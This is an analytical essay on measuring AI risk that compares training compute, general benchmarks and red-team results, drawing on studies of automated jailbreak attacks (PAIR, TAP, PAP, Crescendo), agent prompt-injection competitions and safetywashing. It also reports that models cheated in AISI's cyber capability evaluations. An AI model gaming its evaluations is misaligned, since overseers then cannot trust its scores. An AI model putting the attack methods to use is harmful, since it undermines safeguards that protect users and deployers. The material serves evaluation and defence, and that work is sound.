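Suppose the shop is considering two systems. One is a support agent that can pay refunds and export the customer database. Its model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixteenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The other is a drafting tool built on a model far above the threshold. It has no access to the shop's systems, and staff read every draft before sending it.

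Training compute is a correct basis for singling out the drafting tool's model for early scrutiny. That model may be able to help with cyberattacks or weapons, and it may serve thousands of companies besides the shop. Someone should evaluate it before release, and its planned training compute makes it possible to identify it before it is trained.

But if the shop used compute to choose which system to deploy, it would choose the wrong one. If each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding against the agent and a 10% chance against the drafting tool, then after 100 independent attempts on each, there is a 63% chance that the agent has leaked the database, which cost $400,000 in the earlier example. The drafting tool will have written about ten bad replies, most of which staff will have deleted. The agent is more dangerous to the shop, although it has the smaller model and the lower attack success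 rate.

Even without tools, the large model could be dangerous in some deployments. If its developer offered it in a public chat window, a successful jailbreak could give someone working attack code that they could run without the model. A single such answer might do more damage than the leaked database. Comparing the two risks requires estimates of what attackers would do with each success and how much harm would follow, and these can't be derived from parameter counts or training FLOP.

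Heim and Koessler accept that some models with little training compute pose significant risks, and they expect other rules to cover some of these risks. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes such a division in EU law, which regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. However, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring until December 2027, while those for the largest models continue to apply. A small model that screens job applicants can therefore avoid both sets of duties for now. The shop's refund agent would probably avoid both even after 2027, so testing the agent and restricting the export tool would be up to the shop.

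## General benchmarks as measures of risk

A general benchmark, a fixed test of broad ability, measures capability more directly than training compute does. MMLU-Pro, for example, has multiple-choice questions in 14 categories, including law and physics, and GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

People draw two conclusions about risk from a high score: that the model could do more harm if misused, and that it is harder to attack because it is better at recognising what its developer wants it to refuse. A high score would therefore mean more risk in one respect and less in another. The evidence that capability predicts potential harm is much stronger than the evidence that it predicts resistance to attack.

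### Capability and potential harm

An attacker who gets past a model's safeguards can get only what the model is able to produce. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared the general ability of 26 open chat models with their scores on WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The rank correlation between general ability and hazardous knowledge was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. These models are now old, but a positive correlation is unsurprising, since a model that learns more biology in general also learns more of the dangerous parts.

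Tests of what models can do show a similar trend. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in late 2023 and 50% by the report's publication in December 2025. Earlier in 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for experts with over ten years of experience. Zhu and colleagues also found that jailbreaks reduce the abilities of the most capable models less, so a strong model's score is a better guide to what an attacker would obtain from it than a weak model's score is.

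Safety frameworks such as OpenAI's use capability thresholds because a model's capabilities limit how much it can help an attacker, however inventive the attacker is. The frameworks rely on tests for specific dangerous abilities, and these tests are slow and expensive. General benchmarks are useful as an early sign that it is time to run the tests again.

A general score is a poor substitute for those tests, though. Ren and colleagues' correlations cover models ranging from barely useful to the best open models of their time, so two models a few points apart could easily rank in the opposite order on biology. A developer can also deliberately remove dangerous knowledge from a model and leave its general score almost unchanged.

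What a model knows is also different from how it behaves. Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models gave safe responses more often on one part of a cybersecurity benchmark (a correlation of 0.40) but gave safe suggestions less often on another part (−0.86). And a benchmark score doesn't reflect who will use the model or what tools it will have.

### Attackers and targets of different ability

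The best evidence that capability protects a model comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025), in which language models attacked one another in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. The 22 attackers were open models that the researchers had retrained on about 1,500 harmful examples so that they would not refuse. The 29 targets included the original versions of these models and closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

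The attackers used four methods that imitate human red-teamers:

- PAIR writes a jailbreak, reads the target's reply and revises.
- TAP does the same but develops several versions and keeps the most promising.
- PAP tries different persuasion strategies without revising them.
- Crescendo leads up to the harmful request over a conversation.

Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. A request counted as a success if any try worked, and each pair's success rate was that of its best method.

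More capable models were better attackers, and their average success rate rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores. The paper gives the correlation as above 0.88 in its introduction and above 0.84 in its results, without explaining the difference. Both correlations are strong, and the later analysis uses neither figure. The correlation was weaker for PAIR alone, at 0.67 on a subset of the pairs and 0.62 when the researchers used a different set of harmful requests.

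Some of this relationship reflects basic competence. The smallest attackers often became incoherent after retraining, and any attempt that didn't produce a properly formatted attack counted as a failure. But success correlated more strongly with scores in the social sciences than with scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may rely on psychological insight and persuasion, although they note that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

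More capable models were also harder targets. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues took the highest success rate that any attacker achieved. This rate declined slowly as the targets' MMLU-Pro scores rose to about 0.62, the score of the strongest attacker, and then fell rapidly. A curve fitted to the results had an *R*² of 0.83, meaning that capability accounted for 83% of the variation. The fit excluded four early Llama models, which were much more robust than their scores predicted. Excluding outliers after seeing the results makes a fit look better, and these outliers are important because they show that safety training can make a weak model hard to break.

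The steep fall is also hard to interpret because all the targets clearly above 0.62 were closed models, so comparing capable with less capable targets also meant comparing closed with open ones. To save money, the researchers didn't run Crescendo or PAP against the closed models. Those were the methods that did better against well-protected open models, so the closed models may look more robust than they were.

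The HarmBench classifier that scored the results may also have added errors, since one false positive in 25 tries was enough to make a failure count as a success.

### The S-shaped curve and the forecast for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each target, with the gap in capability between attacker and target as the predictor. They measured the gap in log-odds:

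gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*))

Here *a* and *t* are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the target. On this scale, an improvement from 0.89 to 0.99 is more than four times as large as one from 0.20 to 0.30, which fits the intuition that the last few points are the hardest to gain. They then assumed that the log-odds of success rise in a straight line with the gap:

ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = *k* × gap + *b*

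A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages. Success is close to zero when the attacker is far weaker than the target, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near 100% when the attacker is far stronger. The formula would produce an S from any data, so the finding is that it fitted most targets well. A curve fitted to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models also predicted the results for closed models left out of the fit. The curve for Llama 3 was further to the right, so an attacker needed a larger advantage to achieve the same success.

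To forecast how human testers will do, Panfilov and colleagues took the median curve, with *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79, and assumed that a human would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro. Putting these values into the formula gives:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Forecast success rate for a human |
|---|---|
| 0.62 | 89% |
| 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.898 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 0.7% |

This forecast is that people will struggle to jailbreak models much more capable than themselves. Dziemian and colleagues report that leading models already score above 90% on tests such as MMLU-Pro, so the forecast implies that a human should now succeed on less than a third of such requests within 25 tries.

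The human score is the weakest assumption. Few individuals could score 0.898 across subjects from law to physics, and some excellent jailbreakers would probably do badly. None of the attackers in the experiment scored above about 0.62, so the forecast also extends the curve to a much stronger attacker than any it was fitted to. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that humans will reuse a trick that works on one request on others, which their automated attackers didn't do. Real testers can also make far more than 25 attempts. AISI's experts have found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, and this could be true even if the success rate per request had fallen.

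Based on the finding about attackers, Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever somebody releases a much more capable open model, because attackers could use it. They also recommend measuring how well a new model attacks others before releasing it.

### What the agent competitions found

The two large competitions tested agents against human attackers, and capability predicted the results poorly. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA. More capable models were slightly more robust, with a correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success (*p* = 0.3). With 13 models, the correlation would need to be about −0.55 or stronger to be statistically significant. The result is compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one.

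Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more to its robustness than its raw capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Gemini was among the more capable models and was also the most vulnerable. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models were more robust. The attack success rate fell from 1.3% for Haiku, the smallest model, to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus.

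The earlier Agent Red Teaming competition had similar results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and did better on capability benchmarks, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found no proportional gain in robustness. Two other OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, were about equally capable, but attacks succeeded against them at substantially different rates. Across all the models, the more capable ones had some tendency to be less vulnerable, but according to the paper this was too inconsistent to rely on.

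Longer reasoning, which usually improves benchmark scores, didn't consistently help either. It made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust and made almost no difference to o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason at length but was no more robust than other Gemini models, which couldn't. When the organisers of the later Arena replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, the attacks worked 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it.

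*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) found a larger benefit from reasoning. Against an automated attacker that adapts over a conversation, the same model was substantially more robust with extended reasoning than without it. The paper suggests that reasoning can help a model detect harmful requests framed to look innocent. This is plausible for jailbreaks, but an injected instruction to mark an email as read may not look harmful however long the model reasons about it.

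AISI's work on jailbreaks is consistent with the competition results. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports an *R*² of 0.097 between capability scores and resistance to jailbreaks, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, the same strength as in the Arena. AISI helped run the Arena, and the two figures may draw on some of the same data. Davies attributes the largest gains in robustness to developers' targeted investment in classifiers and training. These gains include the 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak.

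A newer model can be easier to break than an older one from the same company. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with TAP and PAP, two of the methods in Panfilov and colleagues' experiment. Attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed, which makes false positives less likely. If Fable 5.1 is at least as capable as the model it replaced, and capability alone determined the success rate, attacks should have succeeded less often against it.

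### Safetywashing

If safety scores rise automatically as models become more capable, a developer can present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. In 2024, Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" and tested which safety benchmarks allow it.

Their method has three steps:

1. Collect each model's scores on 12 general benchmarks and put them on a common scale.
2. Find the weighted combination of the 12 scores along which the models differ most. This is the capability score, and for chat models it captured 71% of the variation in the results.
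3. Calculate the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always means safer.

A correlation near 1 means that a safety benchmark ranks models in almost the same order as a general test does. For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The table shows some of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
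|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives more helpful answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Calibration error | Its confidence matches its accuracy | 0.20 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It relies less on social stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | It is less inclined to repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
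| WMDP, biology | It knows less that could help make a weapon | −0.88 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists more of them | −0.31 |
| TAP jailbreaks | It resists more of them | −0.43 |
| GCG jailbreaks | It resists more of them | −0.28 |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly measured capability, so a developer could report better results on ETHICS or TruthfulQA without having done anything specifically for safety. Small differences in a metric could matter a great deal. Calibration error had little correlation with accuracy, while the Brier score, another common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because its formula also rewards correct answers.

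Ren and colleagues' jailbreak scores are the share of attacks that failed, so the negative correlations mean that more capable models were slightly easier to break. This is weak evidence against the view that capability protects a model. Panfilov and colleagues appear to reverse the sign when they cite the study as having found a negative correlation between capability and successful jailbreaks.

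The results for base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant, suggest why. In these models, the correlations between capability and resistance to attacks were between −0.62 and −0.79. When little in a model's training makes it refuse, an attack fails mainly because the model can't do what the attacker asked. More capable base models therefore score as less safe because they are better at the task. Later training weakened this relationship in the chat models but didn't reverse it.

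Newer models may behave differently. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.34 (interval 0.03 to 0.60) between capability and resistance to jailbreaks across 41 models, so the more capable models were slightly harder to break. Jailbreak tests can also go out of date. In one version of the paper's test, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test could not rank those 11. Adding published jailbreak templates separated the models again.

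The same paper found that relationships between capability and safety can change depending on which models are included. Its correlation between capability and scores on tests of misaligned conduct was −0.44 for the first 21 models and −0.16 for 40, but the second estimate is too uncertain to rule out the first. Among models from the same developer, the correlation was positive for some developers and negative for others, and averaged close to zero. Models from different developers with similar capability scores had different safety scores, which is consistent with the competition results.

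### Why the results disagree

The choice of models probably explains part of the disagreement. Panfilov and colleagues tested models ranging from some that did little better than guessing on MMLU-Pro to OpenAI's o3, while the competitions mostly compared leading models with one another. A relationship that is clear across a wide range can disappear within a narrow one, just as height predicts success at basketball in the whole population but much less among professionals. The wide range is also less relevant to a buyer, who usually chooses between models of similar ability.

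Safety training probably matters at least as much. The early Llama models resisted far stronger attackers than expected, and later Llama releases went back to the general trend. As with model size, capability may appear to protect a model only because its developer also did more safety training. This objection applies to Panfilov and colleagues' comparison between targets, but not to their finding that stronger attackers do better, because the target and its training stay the same when the attacker changes.

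The *type of attack* differed too. Panfilov and colleagues studied jailbreaks, where a capable model may recognize a role-play or a persuasive story as a trick. The Arena studied indirect prompt injections, in which the harmful action was designed to resemble the agent's normal work. General knowledge helps less there, because the hard part is telling whose instructions to follow. But the Agent Red Teaming competition also included direct attacks and still found no consistent benefit from capability, so the type of attack can't be the whole explanation.

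The target's task can also change how models rank. In the Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 16.2% of the time when operating a computer through its screen and 8.9% when calling tools. Most other models that did both were more vulnerable when calling tools. A single robustness score doesn't show these differences, and one general benchmark couldn't predict both results.

Until an experiment distinguishes between these explanations, a higher benchmark score is at most weak evidence that a leading model is more robust than its rivals.

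### Three measures compared

Red-team results, training compute and general benchmarks support different decisions, partly because they become available at different times.

| | Red-team results | Training compute | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether particular attackers made a particular system fail | The arithmetic that went into training | Performance on fixed tasks, usually with no attacker |
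| When it is available | Once a working system exists, and again after changes | As an estimate before training | Once there is a model to test |
| Cost | From a few thousand dollars for automated attacks to hundreds of thousands for a large competition | Very low | Usually low |
| Ease of gaming | Easy if the developer picks weak testers or trains on the test attacks | Hard to falsify, but distillation and fine-tuning add ability at little cost | Easy if the model has seen the questions or can cheat |
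| Ageing | Fast, as attackers adapt and the system changes | The number stays valid, but the ability it buys increases | Fast, once leading models approach the maximum score |
| Decision it can support | Whether these safeguards are good enough for this deployment | Which models to examine early | Which dangerous abilities to test for next |

The costs vary widely. Panfilov and colleagues spent about $2,000 on access to closed models, plus the cost of running the open ones. The Agent Red Teaming competition offered more than 80 times that $2,000 in prizes alone.

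Models cheat on capability tests as well as safety tests. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model exploits a flaw in the test, its score could overstate its ability to carry out a real attack. Ageing is also a problem for both fixed capability tests and fixed safety tests, though Dziemian and colleagues consider it worse for security.

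### Two models for the shop

Suppose the shop is choosing between two models for its support agent, and the testers used the same attacks and budget for both. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Which looks riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | A |
| General benchmark score | 70% | 85% | B |
| Attack success rate | 2% | 0.5% | A |

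Model B is newer, and its developer used better data and put more work into safety training. It is more capable and harder to attack, although it took a fifth as much compute to train.

If strangers make 1,000 attempts a month and each success costs the shop one $200 refund, the shop would lose $4,000 a month with model A and $1,000 with model B. It should choose B. B's higher benchmark score adds little to the risk, because the refund limit caps the damage from an attack whichever model runs the agent.

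Before training, a regulator who knows only the planned compute could reasonably choose to examine just A, the only model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Once both models exist, the benchmark scores are a good reason to evaluate B for dangerous abilities too.

The order can change again if the developers offer both models in a public chat window. Suppose that people make 100,000 attempts a year to get help with a serious cyberattack, and that the same success rates apply. They would succeed 2,000 times with model A and 500 times with model B. If one in 10,000 successes with A leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, we should expect 0.2 additional attacks a year from A. If B's better answers raise that proportion to one in 1,000, we should expect 0.5 from B. Model B would then be two and a half times as dangerous as A, despite being four times as hard to jailbreak.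 The 15-point difference in benchmark scores is a reason to suspect that B's answers would be more useful to an attacker, but estimating whether they would be twice or ten times as useful would take an uplift study.
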